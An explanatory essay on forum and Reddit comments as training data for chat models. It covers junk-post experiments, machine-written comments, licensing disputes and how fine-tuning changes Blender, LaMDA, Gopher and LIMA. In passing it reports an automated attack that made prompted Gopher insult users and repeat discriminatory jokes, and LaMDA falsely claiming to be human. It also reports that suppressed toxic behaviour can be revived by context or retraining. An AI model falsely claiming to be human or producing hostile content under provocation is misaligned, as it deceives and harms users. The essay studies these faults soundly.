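Reddit relies heavily on its users to remove content that breaks its rules, and each subreddit adds rules of its own. Moderators of a science forum may delete jokes that a humour forum would welcome, so the comments that remain partly reflect each forum's preferences. A program that copies a thread within minutes can also collect comments that moderators later delete, which a program copying it a month later would miss.

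Developers use votes as an easy way to judge quality. Dolma, for example, requires at least three net votes. But readers upvote comments that are funny or that they agree with, as well as accurate ones.

### The "brain rot" experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested what popular posts do to a model that has already finished its training. They used posts from Twitter, now called X, where each post carries a count of likes, reposts, replies and quotes. They added these up to measure popularity and sorted posts from 2021 to 2023 into two extreme groups:

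- "Junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and a popularity above 500, which put them in roughly the top 3%.
- Control posts had more than 100 tokens and a popularity of zero.

Only 1.22 million tokens qualified as control posts, so the researchers used the same amount of junk. They trained four assistant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the posts three times, then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They also varied the share of junk in the mixture.

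The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, which the model was told to reason through step by step before answering. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. AdvBench contains harmful requests, and a higher score means a riskier response. The first row is a copy of the model that had the final fine-tuning but no training on extra text before it. C4 is the collection of ordinary web pages described earlier.

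| Extra training text | ARC-Challenge with written reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Control posts only | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| Junk only | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

The headline result is that science reasoning fell from 72.1 to 57.2 as the share of junk rose from zero to 100%. But training on the control posts had already lowered the score by five points, and the same amount of ordinary web text (C4) lowered it by almost eleven. About half of the 20-point gap between the first row and the junk-only row could therefore come from further training of any kind under this recipe. The drop in the RULER score is more specific to junk, which lowered it by 23 points, compared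 with less than four for C4.

Llama 3 was also the most sensitive of the four models. The other three scored only 4 to 7 points lower on the same science questions when trained on pure junk instead of the control posts. In a separate test without written reasoning, a larger version of Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, also fell from 57.8 to 52.7 after training on junk. That comparison had no control posts, so it doesn't show how much of the loss was due to the junk.

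Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model, selecting posts by popularity alone or by length alone, and found that the two had different effects.

| Posts selected by | ARC-Challenge, control to junk | RULER, control to junk | AdvBench risk, control to junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 75.2 to 65.2 | 90.1 to 73.2 | 61.2 to 89.8 |
| Popularity only | 70.7 to 54.1 | 83.9 to 70.2 | 64.8 to 71.2 |
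| Both | 72.1 to 57.2 | 89.7 to 71.0 | 68.0 to 88.8 |

Popularity damaged reasoning more than shortness did, while shortness did more damage to long-text reading and safety. It makes sense that a model trained on very short posts would get worse at reading long texts. The effect of popularity is harder to explain. Repetition is an unlikely cause, because the junk posts contained fewer duplicates than the control posts. The junk posts were angrier and more negative, but the researchers did not test whether this caused the decline.

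Another experiment sorted posts by quality, using GPT-4o-mini to pick out clickbait, conspiracy theories and other shallow content. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76% of the time. Llama 3 scored 67.7 on the science questions after training only on the low-quality posts and 76.6 after training only on the good ones. When a fifth of the posts were good, it scored 77.6, so the low-quality posts no longer lowered its score.

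After training on short, popular posts, the model often skipped the reasoning it had been told to write. It gave no reasoning in 75% of its wrong answers, compared with 30% for the model trained on posts selected only for being short. Part of the decline may therefore come from learning to answer briefly. But the same training also lowered accuracy from 46.2 to 41.6 when the test did not call for written reasoning, so brevity can't explain the whole decline.

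Further training only partly repaired the damage. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the junk-trained model on up to 50,000 instructions and answers, with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired models were still 17 points behind the original on science reasoning, 9 on RULER and 17 on AdvBench. Training on more web text helped less than fine-tuning. They deliberately used general-purpose data, so they did not test whether examples of careful reasoning would restore that habit.

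### What it means for ordinary pretraining

Xing and colleagues studied updates to a finished model, not pretraining from scratch, so we can learn little from their experiment about what happens when popular posts are a small part of a huge pretraining corpus. Their results suggest that dilution helps a great deal, since a mixture with 20% junk did barely more harm than the control posts alone.

The size of the effect also depends on how strongly each example changes the model. With a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten times smaller, the RULER gap between control posts and junk shrank from 19 points to 4. With a rate ten times larger, even training on the control posts lowered the score to 40. A corpus of 1.22 million tokens is also small, since the replies alone in Blender's Reddit data contain over 40,000 times as many.

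Reddit comments also differ from these posts. Dolma excludes very short comments and those that readers ignored or disliked, but it doesn't single out the most popular ones. The results are a better warning for developers who update a finished model on a fresh batch of popular social media posts. They also give some reason to doubt that a higher vote count always means better training text.

### Comments that no person wrote

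Developers value forum comments because people wrote them, but that has become less certain since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) looked for machine-written text in 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, a program that checks whether a text's wording is more predictable than that of slightly altered versions. Because such programs work badly on short texts, they examined only comments of at least 250 tokens, which left about 9 million of 38 million. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the program gave at least a 99% probability that it was.

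| Subreddit | Highest monthly share of long comments flagged | Month |
|---|---|---|
| r/teenagers | 8.46% | February 2023 |
| r/malefashionadvice | 7.69% | July 2023 |
| r/askscience | 6.33% | July 2023 |
| r/funny | 3.13% | May 2023 |
| r/politics | 1.28% | September 2023 |

Most months were lower than these peaks. The estimate also depends on the cut-off, and lowering it from 99% to 95% doubled the share. The figure for r/teenagers is especially doubtful because the program flagged comments there even before ChatGPT's release. Many of those comments were repetitive and had no punctuation. La Cava and colleagues attribute them to primitive text generators, but teenagers could have written some of them.

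Such mistakes matter because the shares are so small. If a detector catches a share s of machine-written comments and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, then the true share π follows from the flagged share m:

$$m = s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a detector flags 3% of comments and catches 60% of the machine-written ones. The true share of machine-written comments is 2.6% if the detector wrongly flags 1.5% of human comments, but only 0.9% if it wrongly flags 2.5%. For comparison, *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an old OpenAI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of the others. Some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written, but a filter like this could also remove more of some people's writing than others', as toxicity filters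 do with text in some dialects.

Detectors miss machine-written comments too. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was the only language model whose comments Fast-DetectGPT could reliably recognise. Using this detector, the study found that machine-written comments fell by 5.7% in subreddits where people seek information, relative to comparison subreddits. Because this is a relative change, the overall share could have risen in both groups.

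About 2% of active users posted all the machine-written comments that La Cava and colleagues found. Such comments typically made up 10% to 40% of what each of these users posted. Developers who keep usernames could therefore examine whole accounts, much as Ju and colleagues did to find trolls.

A filter that keeps high-scoring comments would not remove machine-written ones. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of machine-written and human comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. They found a consistent difference in only 26, and in 25 of those the machine-written comments scored higher. Ten of the 26 came from a forum for relationship advice. The researchers did not match comments by topic or by how well known the author was, so the wording may not explain the higher scores.

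In most types of subreddit, machine-written comments expressed more admiration and support than human comments but were less likely to draw on shared experience. In debate forums, they also contained less conflict. Training on them would give a model more examples of the supportive tone that assistants already have, and fewer of the anecdotes and disagreements that make forum data useful.

Web pages have the same problem on a larger scale. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. The share was 12% on the most widely linked sites and 28% on the least linked. The overall share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. If a developer applies dialog inpainting to such a page, one model may have written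 the answers and another the questions.

### Paid comments and Reddit's defences

Some planted comments are advertisements. *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that companies post disguised marketing on Reddit so that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini will mention their brands. The immediate targets are chatbots that search Reddit before answering, as one did in the glue-on-pizza case. But the comments stay on the site, and developers may later copy them for training.

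Upvotes are cheap to buy. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), a commentary critical of Reddit, cites a seller's price of two cents per upvote. It estimates that 40 cents is enough to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. At two cents each, the three votes that Dolma requires would cost six cents.

Reddit now uses language models to find coordinated accounts and fake votes that its older programs missed. According to company figures in InternetUA's *Reddit почав воювати зі ШІ його ж зброєю* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the system each day detects about 25,000 new bot posts and comments and blocks some 23 million views of spam. Reddit also reports that users' exposure to spam fell by 20% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race*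 (2026) adds that Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day.

Henderson and colleagues' count works out at roughly 2.5 million comments a day between 2015 and 2018. The 25,000 detections would be about 1% of that, and a smaller share of today's traffic if Reddit's volume has grown along with its audience. They include only what Reddit caught, so they don't show how much machine-written text remains. Novaknown notes that Reddit asks an account to prove there is a person behind it only when Reddit already suspects a bot. A careful advertiser with an old account and a plausible story may never face the check.

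Developers can avoid most of this by using comments from before November 2022, which contain older spam and paid promotion but hardly any text from modern language models. A model trained only on these comments, though, learns nothing from people's later discussions.

### Who can still copy the threads

Access to forum comments increasingly depends on contracts and court cases. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for its licence. Jaźwińska reports in the Columbia Journalism Review that Reddit executives have floated a price that rises as the site becomes more important to AI answers.

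Reddit is also suing companies it accuses of taking comments without a licence. In September 2026, Anthropic lost its bid to keep five of Reddit's claims in federal court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The judge found that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic. The ruling decides which court will hear the claims, but not whether Anthropic is liable.

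In another case, Reddit accuses SerpApi, which extracts data from search results, and Perplexity, an AI search company, of obtaining its posts through Google. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026), the suit can go ahead. A different judge had recently dismissed a similar suit by Google against SerpApi, though Google may refile it. Masnick (2026), a critic of both suits, objects that Reddit's users, not Reddit, hold the copyright in their posts.

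Reddit has also closed off some free copies of its data. In August 2025 it announced that it would block the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, from most of the site. Willison (2025) quotes a report in The Verge that Reddit had caught AI companies scraping its data from the archive.

These restrictions affect both who can train a model and which comments it learns from. Companies with a licence can get recent threads, while researchers without one may have to rely on older collections made by others. Those collections miss recent events and slang, but they probably contain fewer machine-written comments.

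## What later training corrects

Developers who can't get a clean corpus usually correct the model afterwards. Pretraining on a large, noisy corpus teaches the model the language, many facts and how replies tend to relate to messages. Fine-tuning on a small, chosen set then teaches it how to behave. For example, Rashkin and colleagues used fine-tuning to make Reddit-trained models more empathetic.

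Both stages use the same calculation. The small set of chosen examples can have a large effect, probably because it comes last and its answers are similar in manner, unlike forum replies, which range from advice to jokes and insults.

### Blender before and after fine-tuning

After pretraining Blender on Reddit, Roller and colleagues fine-tuned it on four crowdsourced datasets with about 460,000 messages in total. ConvAI2 covers personality, EmpatheticDialogues covers empathy, and Wizard of Wikipedia covers knowledge. The fourth, Blended Skill Talk, mixes all three. Its conversations are between two workers, one of whom could pick from replies suggested by three bots, each trained on one of the other datasets.

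To compare versions, the researchers had crowd workers chat with each model for at least 14 turns, starting from "Hi!". Judges then read two conversations side by side and chose the speaker they would prefer for a long conversation, or the one who sounded more human. The table shows how often they chose the 2.7-billion-parameter versions of Blender.

| Version of Blender | More engaging than Meena | More human than Meena | More engaging than a person |
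|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 53% | 56% | 36% |
| Reddit, then fine-tuning | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| The same, with no minimum reply length | 50% | 46% | 21% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped. Without it, Blender was about as engaging as Meena, which also learned from social media alone. But the last row shows that reply length mattered at least as much. The best version had a minimum reply length of 20 tokens. When the researchers removed that minimum, its average reply fell from 21 tokens to fewer than 10, and it lost its advantage over Meena. The Reddit-only version presumably had the same minimum, so the first two rows give the fairer estimate of what fine-tuning added.

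The test also suited the fine-tuning data, since both consist largely of strangers getting to know each other. But the fine-tuned model picked up habits from that data. It used the phrase "have any hobbies" 34 times in 100 conversations, while people never used it in the same number of messages. Roller and colleagues suspect that the model also learned from ConvAI2 to change the subject before a conversation went deep.

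### What LaMDA's fine-tuning changed

Google mixed forum dialogue with other text from the start. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, give the composition of its 1.56 trillion words of pretraining text:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Dialogue from public forums | 50% |
| C4 web pages | 12.5% |
| Programming sites, including question-and-answer sites and tutorials | 12.5% |
| English Wikipedia | 12.5% |
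| Other English web pages | 6.25% |
| Web pages in other languages | 6.25% |

For fine-tuning, crowd workers held about 18,000 conversations with the model. Other workers labelled whether its replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe, or used a search tool to correct its factual claims. All this data was less than 0.001% of the size of the pretraining data.

The model learned to predict the labels as well as to write replies. When someone sends a message, it generates several candidates, discards those it rates unsafe, and ranks the rest by

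$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Thoppilan and colleagues also used this small set of human ratings to filter a much larger set of forum replies. They scored 2.5 million turns from the pretraining dialogues, kept 800,000, and fine-tuned the model on those.

| Replies judged | Pretrained only, 137 billion parameters | Fine-tuned, 2 billion | Fine-tuned, 137 billion |
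|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 81.8% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 74.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.4% | 25.7% |
| Safe, after provocative messages | 88.0% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Supported by a known source, if factual | 57.9% | 53.0% | 73.2% |

Size alone did little to improve safety. The pretrained model's safety score rose from 84.8% to 88.0% as the model grew from 2 to 137 billion parameters, and the smallest fine-tuned model was safer than the largest pretrained one. Knowledge depended more on size, since the small fine-tuned model supported a smaller share of its claims than the large pretrained one did.

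Published examples show forum habits in the pretrained model's replies. When a user asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the reply was "Why was it removed?", which would make sense under a deleted post. When another user asked which essential oil to use for a kidney infection, the reply recommended uranium. After fine-tuning, the reply to the first question was that there was never a justification for attacking innocent people, and the reply to the second was to see a doctor.

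The fine-tuned model still falsely claimed to be human. When someone asked how long pickling takes, it described how it usually ferments its own cucumbers and linked to a recipe. The fine-tuning had not targeted such claims. Thoppilan and colleagues told workers not to fact-check statements about an invented persona, such as having baked three cakes last week.

### Prompting Gopher instead

A developer might also try to skip the dialogue stage and tell a large model to converse. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Scaling Language Models* with Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. When given only a question, Gopher tended to continue it like a blog post, so the researchers wrote a prompt that described a polite, knowledgeable assistant and began a conversation between it and a user.

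Gopher's developers then made a second version by fine-tuning the model on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue filtered from MassiveWeb, the web portion of its pretraining data. They gave both versions the same prompt and had people compare the replies. Over 1,400 ratings, raters preferred each version half the time.

The paper's main text gives the margin of error as 0.04%, which is impossibly small for 1,400 ratings. An appendix table gives the result as 0.50 ± 0.04, or 50% give or take four percentage points. The fine-tuning could therefore have made a small difference in either direction, but a gain like Blender's is very unlikely.

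This suggests that a large enough model doesn't need a separate stage of training on web dialogue. It may still need such dialogue in pretraining, because Gopher had already trained on the collection from which the researchers filtered it. The selected text also resembled interview transcripts more than forum threads. A fair test would remove web dialogue from pretraining.

Fine-tuning can still help, despite this result. Blender and LaMDA improved after training on examples that people had written or labelled for the purpose, whereas Gopher's second stage used more text of a kind already in its training data. The prompt was also a weak safeguard. Rae and colleagues describe an automated attack that got the prompted model to insult the user and repeat discriminatory jokes from its training data.

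### A thousand chosen examples

Meta's *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how small the second stage can be by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 requests and their answers.

| Source | Examples | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 400 | Automatic rules |
| wikiHow, a site of instructional articles | 200 | Sampled by category, then cleaned automatically |
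| r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit for short fiction | 150 | By hand, from the most upvoted posts |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a set of language tasks | 50 | One example from each of 50 tasks, some lightly edited |
| The researchers | 200 | They wrote the requests and answers |

The Stack Exchange rules favoured high-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone. The top answer qualified only if it scored at least 10, had between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and didn't mention other answers or use "I" or "my". Excluding first-person answers removes anecdotes along with claims that a machine can't truthfully make.

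Zhou and colleagues selected Reddit examples by hand because witty or sarcastic comments often outscore serious ones there, so a minimum score would have let in many jokes. For training, they took no advice from Reddit, only 150 stories and poems, which don't have to be true. They used 70 questions from r/AskReddit only for testing, and left out the answers because they considered them unreliable.

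People found LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons on 300 requests. In a separate experiment with a smaller LLaMA, ChatGPT rated a model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. Using up to sixteen times as many filtered answers brought no further gain.

Some of that half point may come from length, since the filter removed short answers. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) selected the 1,000 longest examples from Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, and refined them. Fine-tuning on the refined examples made models follow instructions better than fine-tuning on LIMA's set did. A model can therefore write a good small set, so carefully selecting human forum answers is not the only way to get one.

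LIMA was trained on 1,000 examples, none of which was a conversation with several turns, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test chats. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues. They wrote ten themselves and adapted the other 20 from Stack Exchange comment chains, editing the comments to sound like an assistant. The new version failed on one of 46 turns, and its share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Ten chats make a small test, but the improvement is too large to be chance. Thirty dialogues are probably too few to teach conversation from nothing. More likely, LLaMA had learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the dialogues taught it when to use that ability.

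### Training for later turns

More recent assistants still often answer worse in the middle of a conversation than at the start. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) measures this by giving a model the same request twice, once on its own and once after up to seven earlier exchanges on related subjects. GPT-4.1 then chooses the better answer. If the earlier exchanges made no difference, each answer would win half the time.

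| Model | Answer given later in a conversation wins |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% |

Larger models did no better here. Graf and colleagues blame the weak Olmo results on open training data that consists mostly of single exchanges. To make longer conversations, they took requests from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4.1 write paraphrases of each request or questions related to it. They placed these before the original request and generated an answer to each. They also made some conversations by self-talk, in which a model plays the user.

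They added 10,000 of these conversations to Olmo 3 7B's training, either as further fine-tuning or as part of preference training. As a check, they repeated both experiments with every added conversation cut to its first exchange. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Later answer wins | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, nothing added | 30.1% | 81.3 | 66.7 |
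| Added conversations | 41.9% | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| The same, cut to one exchange | 40.2% | 73.0 | 59.7 |
| Preference training, nothing added | 35.0% | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Added conversations | 40.9% | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| The same, cut to one exchange | 38.9% | 83.4 | 68.0 |

The single exchanges produced most of the improvement, including about ten of the twelve points gained in fine-tuning. Much of the gain therefore came from more chat data of any length. The longer conversations helped more clearly when the judge compared Olmo's later answers with GPT-4's standalone ones. In that comparison, Olmo's win rate rose from 10% to 17% with single exchanges and to 21% with full conversations. Fine-tuning also made the model somewhat worse on other tests, while preference training did not.

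Every request in the benchmark makes sense by itself. The test therefore measures whether earlier turns distract a model, but not whether the model can work out what "the other one" refers to or clear up a misunderstanding. Those are the skills that models learn least from short forum threads.

### Chat logs as another proxy

Chat logs such as WildChat are now an alternative to forum comments as a source of human turns. The people in them write to one partner and respond to what it wrote, so they have no audience to amuse, and the human turns in a conversation don't come from several authors.

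*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations between people and assistants to train models that play the user, which developers need for testing assistants over many turns. Developers usually tell an assistant to act as a user. Naous and colleagues instead reversed the roles in the training data, so that the model learned to predict the person's messages from the assistant's. They gave it a one-line summary of what the person wanted and taught it to produce a special token when the person would stop. Their 343,951 training conversations contain around 700,000 user messages, a tiny fraction of the billions of comments on Reddit.

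The resulting model, UserLM-8b, behaved much more like a user than GPT-4o did. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. A person who wanted to know the answer would not supply one, but GPT-4o supplied one 61% of the time and UserLM-8b 6% of the time. GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation at the right point.

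As the assistant, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of simple mathematics and programming tasks when another GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. But part of the drop may have occurred because UserLM-8b passed on less of the information in each task (about 76%, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o) and often added its own requirements.

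Older text is still needed alongside chat logs. UserLM-8b worked better when its training started from a model that had only been pretrained than from a finished assistant, probably because pretraining text is closer to how people write. Chat logs also show how people address a machine, which may differ from how they address each other. Naous and colleagues did not compare the logs with forum text.

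Training on conversation logs can also bring back faults that fine-tuning had reduced. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million replies from Meta's public BlenderBot and treated users' reactions as a sign of quality. For each message, the bot generated 20 candidate replies, and a classifier picked the one most likely to get the desired reaction.

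| Reaction sought | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies | Lead over the ordinary bot in human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary bot) | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| The user replies at all | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1 point |
| The user writes at least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12 points |
| The user sounds joyful and writes at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 points |

Provocation keeps people writing, as it does in political Reddit threads. Pang and colleagues found that the choice of signal matters, and that the joyful signal improved the bot without making it more hostile. The rates seem to be based on about 200 replies each, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

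### Whether a fault is gone or only rarer

Fine-tuning may make a model less likely to write in a hostile manner without removing its ability to do so, so a low rate of bad replies in testing doesn't show that the fault is gone. Zhou and colleagues propose a similar idea, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which style to use.

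If so, the context can bring a fault back. Suppose a fine-tuned model writes in a hostile manner 0.1% of the time, and a user then sends a message that is 100 times as common in hostile conversations as in others. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a hostile reply becomes

$$\frac{0.001 \times 100}{0.001 \times 100 + 0.999} \approx 9\%$$

Fine-tuning removed most of Blender's offensive replies in crowd workers' polite chats but only about half of them in Reddit conversations. LIMA's replies also retained a forum habit that its filters had targeted. When a user proposed secretly drugging a neighbour's dog, the reply began with a claim to have used an antihistamine to quiet dogs before.

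Several kinds of evidence can help show whether later training has removed a fault or only made it rare. Ordinary testing is the weakest. If none of 300 replies shows the fault, the true rate could still be about 1%, and higher in contexts the test left out. Trying to provoke the fault is better, because testers look for contexts where it survives. But if they fail, someone else may still succeed.

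Retraining gives more direct evidence. If a fault has really gone, a model should need about as much training to learn it again as a model that never had it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) applied this test to abilities in models trained on artificial tasks. After fine-tuning had apparently erased an ability, very small changes to the model were often enough to restore it. Even when performance had become poor, retraining restored it in fewer steps than a comparison model needed. The models were small and the abilities simple, so the result may not fully apply to how a large assistant behaves.

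OpenAI researchers also found internal features for sarcasm and a "toxic persona" in GPT-4o, which had already been trained as an assistant. Strengthening these features made the model misbehave, which suggests that later training had not deleted what the model learned about such writing.

But later training does more than hide old habits. When Naous and colleagues trained models to imitate users, starting from an assistant gave worse results even with the same hundreds of thousands of conversations, so some effects of the assistant training lasted. Fine-tuning also doesn't fix every fault, and the models trained on junk posts recovered only partly. In one small model, keeping toxic text in the pretraining data made toxicity easier to suppress, but the model could still produce it if someone undid the suppression.

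None of these studies ran the decisive experiment on forum habits, which would give the same fine-tuning to two models, one pretrained with the comments and one without. Researchers would then send both models provocative messages and measure how quickly the habits returned in each.
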